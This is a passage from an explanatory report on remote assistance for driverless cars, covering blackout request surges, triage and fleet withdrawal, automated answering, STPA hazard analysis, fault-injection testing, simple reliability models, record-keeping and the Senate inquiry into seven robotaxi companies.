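A dark traffic signal is a good case for a car to act without asking, because the operator's answer is nearly always to stop, take turns and proceed when the junction is clear. The rule for asking already favours acting alone when many requests are queued, since a longer wait does more harm. To apply the rule, the on-board agent needs the current waiting time from the operations centre. Otherwise a car might ask because it expects an answer in ten seconds, then wait five minutes.

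Telling every car in a district to stop asking can be dangerous. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of San Francisco's junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive against an officer's signal. The blackout marking should therefore stop cars only from asking whether a signal is dark, and they should still be able to ask about a person in the road. The marking should also expire, because power returns to some streets before others.

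Where the cars do need a person, one answer could serve many of them. Suppose the 7,000 crossings took place at 200 junctions and each answer took a minute. Answering a separate question for each crossing would take 70 operators 100 minutes. If the centre instead asked two people about each junction and sent the result to every car nearby, it would need only 400 answers, which the same staff could give in about six minutes. The operators would have to repeat this periodically as lights came back on.

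Only answers about lasting conditions at a place, such as a junction where the traffic lights are out, are suitable for sharing between cars. A shared answer needs a location, a direction of approach and an expiry time, and each car should check it against its own cameras. If the shared answer is that the lights are out but a car sees a green one, the car should send its own request.

Sharing also concentrates errors. If operators are wrong 2% of the time and answer 800 cars separately, about 16 cars get a wrong answer. With one shared answer, there is a 98% chance that no car gets a wrong answer and a 2% chance that all 800 do. The average is the same, but the bad outcome is much worse, which is why the example uses two people per junction. The extra minute of work is easy to justify when so many cars rely on the answer.

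### Which request comes first

If operators answer requests in order of arrival, one involving an ambulance can wait behind a question about a dirty cabin. *A Path Forward* (Butron, 2022) describes how Motional ranked requests. The company gave high priority to crashes and scenes with emergency vehicles, and also considered whether the car had a passenger, how long it had been stuck, and whether it was merely standing in a traffic jam.

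A simple rule is to estimate the harm that each car causes per minute, divide it by the minutes an operator needs, and start with the highest result. In this invented example, one operator has three requests, listed in order of arrival:

| Stopped car | Harm per minute | Minutes needed | Solved after, by arrival | Solved after, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the kerb with a passenger | 2 | 1 | 1 min | 3.5 min |
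| In a junction | 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 min | 2.5 min |
| In front of an ambulance | 100 | 2 | 3.5 min | 2 min |

Serving requests in order of arrival results in 382 units of total harm, while serving them by rank results in 257, about a third less. But ranking makes the passenger at the kerb wait longer, and in a real surge that passenger might wait indefinitely as more urgent cases keep arriving. A request should therefore move up the list the longer it waits.

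Ranking needs information that the car may not have. A car that has stopped at a junction can report that it is blocking a lane, but it may not detect an ambulance six vehicles behind it. People on the street can see the ambulance, and Lurie's texts contained the kind of detail a ranking system needs. A call from the fire service should move the car it concerns to the top of the list, which is another reason to staff the hotline separately.

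The cars also block one another. Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout and suggested that some cars may have to be freed before others. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, described a line of robotaxis in which the first "doesn't know what to do" and the rest turn into "paperweights". If ten cars in such a line each send a request, operators could answer the nine behind the first without getting any car moving. Each car should report when another car from the fleet is blocking it, so that the centre can treat the line as one request and start at the front.

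Smith also suspected that companies manage surges badly, and that poor sorting and assignment could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Waymo has since told the city that it created a triage system, but it has not explained how the system ranks requests. Ranking would only shift delays to the cars where they do less harm. 70 people could still answer at most 70 one-minute requests a minute, so about 380 cars would still be waiting in the blackout example.

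### Waiting at the kerb and withdrawing the fleet

A car that waits at the kerb does far less harm than one that waits in a junction. If the centre reports a wait of more than, say, 30 seconds, the on-board agent can look for a legal space before it asks for help, or move to one while it waits. Kerb space is limited in a crowded city, and 380 cars at six metres each need almost 2.3 kilometres of it. The centre should therefore spread the waiting cars over many streets and keep new cars out of the area.

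When too many vehicles ask for help at once, the company running them has to take cars off the road. Zoox's letter to Senator Markey describes an early form of this. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more people or transfer sessions to another centre. Staff workload is a better trigger than a report of blocked streets, because staff become busy before the streets fill up.

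Waymo waited almost an hour after requests surged before it suspended service. Its representatives told the city that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic. The concern for passengers is reasonable, but it applies only to occupied cars. A company can immediately stop accepting new trips and park its empty cars while the occupied ones finish their trips.

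Sending every car back to the depot at once would make the queue worse. If the trip takes 20 minutes and a car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, 800 cars send about 3,200 requests on the way. Parked cars send hardly any. If only 300 cars move at a time, each needs an operator for about one minute in six, so the workload is 300 / 6 = 50 operators and there is almost no queue. Each trip then takes about 24 minutes including the answers, and three waves would return the whole fleet in a little over 70 minutes. Waymo returned its cars in waves in December, after parking them.

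The depot may also have lost power, as some of Waymo's facilities had. A car that cannot charge on arrival needs enough energy left to wait, and the cars that ran out of charge on 4 July had to be towed. The agent should therefore report the car's remaining charge early, so that the centre can bring in the cars with the least charge first.

### Reducing ordinary demand

The surest way to shorten a queue is to build vehicles that need less help. Motional says static obstacles' share of its requests fell from about 90% to about 6% because its vehicles got better at lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. The share could have fallen because static obstacles led to fewer requests or because other problems led to more.

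| | Static obstacles | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2026, if everything else stayed the same | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 2026, if the total stayed the same | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The staff have almost 90% less work in the second row but as much as before in the third, where the work is probably harder because the cars now handle the simple cases. Motional could show which row is closer to the truth by publishing requests per thousand miles. Even if ordinary requests fell sharply, staff could still be overloaded during a blackout, since a car that rarely requests help with parked vans may still request it at every dark traffic signal.

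### Software that answers in place of people

The most direct way to increase capacity is to let software in the operations centre answer requests. Butron described a step towards this in 2022. When an operator draws a path around an obstacle and the car follows it successfully, Motional can use that path to train a neural network. The network can then propose a path to the operator when a car meets a similar scene. Motional also planned to have operators judge the proposals of new driving software before it installed the software in cars.

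In that design a person still approves every path. The next step would be to remove that approval for some requests and have a program in a data centre answer them. The program could answer hundreds of cars at once and use information that a single car lacks, such as the utility's outage map or pictures from other cars at the same junction.

The objection to answering with software is that a second program may repeat the first one's mistake, especially if it learned from the same recordings and uses the same images. A car asks for help because its own software is unsure or stuck, and a person is useful because people tend to make different mistakes. Cummings makes a related point in Insurance Journal, that remote operations exist so that people can step in when the system fails to respond properly.

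Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a car's own best guess is wrong in 100 of 1,000 requests. A person corrects 90 of those errors but introduces 10 new ones among the other 900 requests, leaving 20 wrong answers. A program trained on the same data corrects only 30 errors and introduces no new ones, leaving 70 wrong answers. The program is still right 93% of the time, but it has corrected less than a third of the car's mistakes.

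The objection is strongest for requests about what the car sees, such as whether a school bus has its signals on. It is weaker where the software has an independent source of information. An outage map does not share the camera's errors, so software that combines the map with the camera's images could confirm that a traffic signal is out about as well as a tired operator with a long queue. Software could also check whether a cabin is clean, since a mistake there injures nobody. During a surge in requests, this would free human operators to interpret officers' gestures and deal with crashes and blocked ambulances.

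German law limits how far a company can automate its answers to vehicles, because the technical supervisor who approves a manoeuvre must be a natural person. Elsewhere, a company that automates them should at least have the program pass a request to a person when it cannot determine the answer. The company also has to plan for the program to fail, since a fault in a central answering service could stop a whole fleet.

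## Testing the agent and estimating the reliability of the whole

The vehicle, the network and the operator can each work as designed and still cause a crash together. Engineers therefore have to test the combination as well as the parts. A sensible order is:

1. analyse the hazards on paper
2. run the software in simulation
3. inject faults, such as lost messages and wrong answers
4. repeat the most important tests with real vehicles on a closed course
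5. drive on public roads with a safety driver on board
6. monitor the service after the safety driver has left.

The later steps cost more or put more people at risk, so it is better to find mistakes early. When a later step reveals a new hazard, the engineers should add it to the analysis and repeat the tests it affects.

### Hazards without a broken part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The engineer lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each command, the engineer asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, wrong for the situation, too early, too late, too short or too long, and then looks for what could cause each harmful case. The method suits remote operation because a response that is correct for an outdated image can cause a crash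 even when no component has failed.

*Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) applied STPA to remote driving with a steering wheel and pedals. It identified 17 unsafe control actions for the brake alone, including braking too late for an object ahead and braking too hard with another vehicle close behind. It also listed 27 possible causes of one of these actions, failing to brake for an object ahead. The causes include dirt on the camera lens, video compression that hides the object, a network that delivers data in the wrong order, reflections on the operator's screen and too little training. Most of the causes are not hardware failures, so a test that only switched components off would miss them.

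University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* applies the same questions to the messages that hand a vehicle over to a remote operator, including a request that gets lost. For remote assistance, an engineer could apply them to the instruction "proceed":

| Question | Unsafe case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What if nobody gives it? | The vehicle keeps blocking an ambulance | Withhold the answer |
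| What if someone gives it in the wrong situation? | A school bus still has its signals on | Send a false "proceed" |
| What if it comes too early or too late? | The gap in traffic has closed | Delay a correct answer |
| What if it lasts too long? | Permission to pass one parked van also covers the next | Place a second van down the street |

In *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024) analysed a model fleet of 100 to 300 robotaxis whose remote staff monitor the vehicles continuously and can send commands but cannot steer. They combined STPA with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its causes, and event sequence diagrams, which work forwards from an event to its possible outcomes. They identified 43 high-level hazards and 912 ways failures could contribute to them.

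Their report lists 20 of these hazards that involve remote staff. Ten have the highest of five risk levels, including an operator who fails to notice that a vehicle needs to stop and one who sends the wrong command. Communication problems contribute to 16 of the 20. The risk levels are expert judgements of frequency, severity and controllability, so they are useful for ranking hazards but not for predicting how many failures a fleet will have. The ranking would also change for a company like Waymo, where staff do not monitor vehicles continuously and the vehicle has to detect the problem first.

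Kamaraj, Domeyer and Lee also use STPA in *Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation* and point to the complications of having several operators manage several vehicles. For example, two operators might send conflicting answers to one request, so the agent needs a rule for which answer to follow.

### Simulation and injected faults

In simulation, engineers can repeat a scene exactly and change one thing at a time. The software in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* can also run on a full-size vehicle, but the researchers tested it only in simulation to isolate the effect of delay. Developers of an on-board agent should likewise simulate the same code they will install in the vehicle.

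Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the system responds. *Simulated fault-injection of a network link*, from the European research project VALU3S, uses the written requirements to select the network faults that could threaten safety or performance. In the project's test cases for remote driving, the vehicle must stay drivable when commands arrive less than 150 milliseconds late and must trigger a safety stop at 150 milliseconds. Both tests are necessary because a vehicle that always stopped would pass the second one.

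Some tests need a person at the controls. In a study presented at the VERDI research workshop in 2023, people drove in a simulator while software disturbed the connection. Losing 5% of the data packets clearly reduced their ability to control the vehicle safely, and combining that loss with a 50-millisecond delay led to crashes. The figures apply only to that set-up, but they are a good reason to test packet loss as well as delay.

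For remote assistance, four faults deserve their own tests:

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped packets | Discard 1%, 5% and 20% of messages, then all of them | The heartbeat timer runs out at its set limit, and no resent instruction runs twice |
| Late answer | Hold a correct answer until it has expired | The agent rejects it and sends a new picture |
| Wrong answer | Replace a correct answer with a false one | The agent refuses it if the vehicle has contrary evidence |
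| Stale video | Keep sending an old frame | The operator's screen covers the picture, and the agent rejects any answer based on it |

The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) compared faults injected at random times with faults injected in situations that STPA had identified as dangerous. The researchers ran 5,640 experiments, which would take about 55 hours at 35 seconds each, and measured how often faults that took effect led to hazards.

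The same measure is useful for the on-board agent. Suppose a tester freezes the video 1,000 times, a request is open in 50 of those cases, and the vehicle carries out an outdated answer in 5 of those 50. The failure rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 0.5%, which understates the failure rate by a factor of 20.

### From the test track to public roads

A closed course adds real brakes, radio signals, glare and dirt, which simulations often get wrong. May Mobility's letter to Senator Markey describes a similar progression for training remote staff, who start with simulations, then work with live vehicles on non-public roads, and finally do supervised training on public roads. A company could test new software in the same stages with its actual operators, because an engineer who already knows the right answer may not react like someone seeing the scene for the first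 time.

Tests also have to continue after each update, since a change to the vehicle's perception can alter which bad instructions it catches. Waymo says in its letter that it validates in every software release cycle that the vehicle refuses unsafe path suggestions. It does not say how many suggestions it tests or how many the vehicle refuses.

Road trials with a safety driver show how often hard situations arise, but they provide limited evidence about rare failures. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one hard situation in 1,000 ends in failure therefore takes about 3,000 hard situations with no failures. If 100 test vehicles each meet one hard situation a day, that takes a month, and the count may have to start again after a major software update.

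Once the service is driverless, the company can measure the operators' error rate by mixing recorded requests, for which the correct answers are known, into their normal work. This puts no one at risk as long as the operators' answers to the recordings never reach a vehicle.

### A model of 1,000 hard situations

A simple model with invented numbers can show where improvements would help most. Suppose a fleet's vehicles need help in 1,000 situations.

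- The vehicle fails to recognise 1% of them and drives on without asking. That makes 10 failures.
- Operators answer 2% of the other 990 wrongly, which makes 19.8 wrong answers. The acceptance check misses half of these, leaving 9.9 failures.
- The link fails in 0.5% of the 990, or about 5 cases. The vehicle then stops by itself, and one stop in ten is unsafe. That makes 0.5 failures.

The total is about 20. As a formula, it is

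F = N [u + (1 − u)(em + ls)],

where N is the number of hard situations, u is the share the vehicle fails to recognise, e is the operators' error rate, m is the share of errors the check misses, l is the rate of link failure, and s is the share of unsafe stops. The formula ignores the few wrong answers that a failed link would have blocked.

| Change | Failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4 |
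| Halve the situations the vehicle fails to recognise | 15.4 |
| Halve the operators' errors | 15.4 |
| Halve the errors that the check misses | 15.4 |
| Halve both the operators' errors and the share the check misses | 13.0 |
| Make the link perfect | 19.9 |

With these numbers, a perfect link prevents only half a failure, while each of the other three improvements prevents about five on its own. A better acceptance check may be the cheapest of them, because one software update reaches every vehicle, whereas the company has to train each new operator.

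Better recognition can also cause new failures. Suppose the company halves the number of unrecognised situations by making its vehicles ask for help more readily, and this adds 2,000 requests about scenes that the vehicles would have handled correctly alone. If operators answer 0.5% of these wrongly and the check misses half of the errors, the change causes five new failures, which cancel its benefit.

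The ranking depends on the location and on how much harm each failure does. In a district with poor coverage, where the link fails in 5% of cases and half of the stops are unsafe, lost connections alone cause about 25 failures. In the original example, unsafe stops and wrong answers do equal total harm if each unsafe stop does 20 times as much harm as a wrong answer.

Engineers must also decide what counts as an unsafe stop, because a company that counted every completed stop as a success would underestimate s.

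### Why the errors are not independent

The model multiplies the operators' error rate by the share of errors that the check misses. This is valid only if the check works equally well on easy and difficult scenes, which is unlikely because the operator and the vehicle rely on the same cameras. Low sun, for example, may hide a school bus's lights from both.

Suppose the picture is poor in 10% of the 990 situations. Both averages stay the same as before, but they now hide a large difference:

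| | Poor picture | Clear picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 99 | 891 | |
| Operators' error rate | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Share of errors the check would miss | 95% | 45% | 50% |
| Failures | 10.3 | 4.0 | |

There are now about 14 failures instead of 10, although neither average has changed. More than two-thirds occur in the 10% of situations where the picture is poor. The average of e × m equals the product of their averages plus the covariance of e and m, which is positive when both are high in the same situations.

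Other parts of the model depend on each other too. A weak connection blurs the picture and is also more likely to fail. In Ma and colleagues' fault tree, a fault that the vehicle fails to diagnose also leaves the operator with incomplete information, just when the vehicle most needs help.

Engineers should therefore inject faults together, for example a wrong answer while the lens is dirty and the connection is weak. They should also measure directly how many wrong answers the vehicle carries out, instead of multiplying two separate results. To reduce the dependence, the check needs evidence that the operator did not use, such as lidar, a second camera or a map of planned closures.

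### What to record

An average cannot explain a particular incident, so investigators need a record of it. Laws such as Germany's already require part of this record. For each request, a company should keep:

- the pictures as the operator saw them, with the times when the camera captured them and the screen displayed them
- the question, the possible answers and the vehicle's own estimate before it asked
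- the operator's identity, the answer and the time of each input
- the result of every acceptance test, with the measured values
- the state of the link, including delays and missing heartbeats
- the versions of the software and map
- the vehicle's path, speed and surroundings until the manoeuvre ended.

The vehicle and the operations centre should record each request under the same number. The vehicle has to store its records on board, because investigators may need to understand a lost connection. After a case like the school bus in Austin, they could use both sets of records to distinguish a frozen picture from a misread question or a careless answer.

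Three of the companies' letters describe quite different records:

| Company | What it says it logs | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Each session from the moment a specialist opens the tool, linked to that person's user identification | Whether the record includes the wait before the specialist joined |
| May Mobility | Every proposal by remote staff, in the vehicle's log; screen recordings of their shifts | How long it keeps the recordings |
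| Motional | Remote assistance interactions, kept under its data retention policy | What each log contains and how long it lasts |

May Mobility's screen recordings would be the most useful for an investigator because they show what the operator had in view, and because the company does not keep the raw data streamed to its staff after a session. However, the company makes the recordings for training and internal improvement, and it deletes its logs and data when their retention periods end.

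According to Interiano, Aurora's protocols require a safety analysis if a truck crashes while a session is active. Taken literally, that rule would not cover a crash one minute after the session closed, even if the specialist's advice had caused it. Extending the rule to cover a fixed period after each session would close this gap.

### Five measures for outsiders

Five measures would give regulators and the public most of what they need to judge whether remote assistance works, without access to every log. The last column shows what the seven companies disclosed in their letters to the senator or, for Waymo, in a California filing.

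| Measure | How to count it | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | Requests per 1,000 miles, with withdrawn requests listed separately | No figures |
| Time to answer | The median and the slowest 1% | Waymo: "a matter of seconds" on average |
| Share of wrong answers | Independent review of a random sample | No figures |
| Share of bad instructions refused | Deliberately bad instructions in standard tests | No figures |
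| Time stopped in traffic | Minutes stopped in a traffic lane per 1,000 miles | Waymo: the number of long stops in one area during the San Francisco blackout |

The companies probably have much of this information. Waymo measures its remote staff by correctness and handling time. Motional tracks how long its operators take to connect and resolve a request, and Tesla audits random cases to see whether its operators acted correctly.

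Estimating an error rate precisely enough to be useful takes a large sample. If reviewers find 20 wrong answers among 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 3%, so a company with a measured rate of 2% is not clearly better than one with 2.5%. Reviewers should also calculate a separate error rate for difficult requests.

California's count of "stoppage events" is the closest existing measure of time stopped in traffic. Waymo objects that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the vehicle needed the help it got. This is a fair objection to treating each stop as a failure of the ADS, but it matters less for measuring obstruction, because the stop delays the drivers behind in either case. Total minutes would measure obstruction better than the number of stops, since one vehicle that blocks a lane for 50 minutes does more harm than ten that each block it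 for two. Waymo still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

### What the Senate inquiry obtained

Senator Edward J. Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions on 3 February 2026, and his staff followed up through March. His office's report found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help vehicles, and that only Waymo has a substantial share of remote staff without an American driving licence. The other three main findings concern Waymo's overseas staff, the latency limits that each company appears to set for itself, and the companies' assurances about dangerous advice.

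The companies gave different reasons for withholding the frequency. May Mobility argued that the lack of standard definitions makes such figures misleading. Waymo called its figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress, and said the raw number of requests was "not material" to judging its ADS. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies".

May Mobility's argument is a good reason for regulators to define what counts as a request, but it does little to justify publishing nothing. Waymo's concern about competitors is more substantial, though a regulator could receive the figures in confidence and publish them after a delay. Nuro's security concern does not justify withholding a simple rate, which would be of little use to an attacker.

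According to the senator's report, frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. This is a reasonable point about how much human work the service needs, but the frequency of help is a poor measure of safety because overconfident software also seldom requests it. The share of wrong answers would reveal more, but the senator did not ask for that figure.

He did ask about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, although May Mobility also pointed to its federal crash reports. Nuro said it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents, but that does not show whether remote staff contributed to any other incident.

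### The audit of Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo has gone further than the others by having its remote assistance programme audited. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had carried out the audit. The auditors reviewed the training and how Waymo implemented its practices, and spent several days watching operations at a site. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. In a later letter, Waymo said the auditors also examined whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

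The audit is useful evidence that an outside body saw the procedures in use, but weak evidence about how often they work. The announcement gives no error rate, response times, number of sessions examined or list of shortcomings. It also does not identify the site audited, although Waymo's centres in the United States and the Philippines differ in their staff and tasks. A second TÜV SÜD audit, announced at the same time, covered how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough to deploy.

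Two months after the announcement, a remote agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Staff can follow a sound procedure and still misjudge a scene, so one error does not show that the auditors were mistaken. A future audit could also measure outcomes by sending deliberately wrong answers to vehicles on a closed course, reviewing a random sample of real sessions, and publishing both failure rates. Waymo could keep the recordings confidential.
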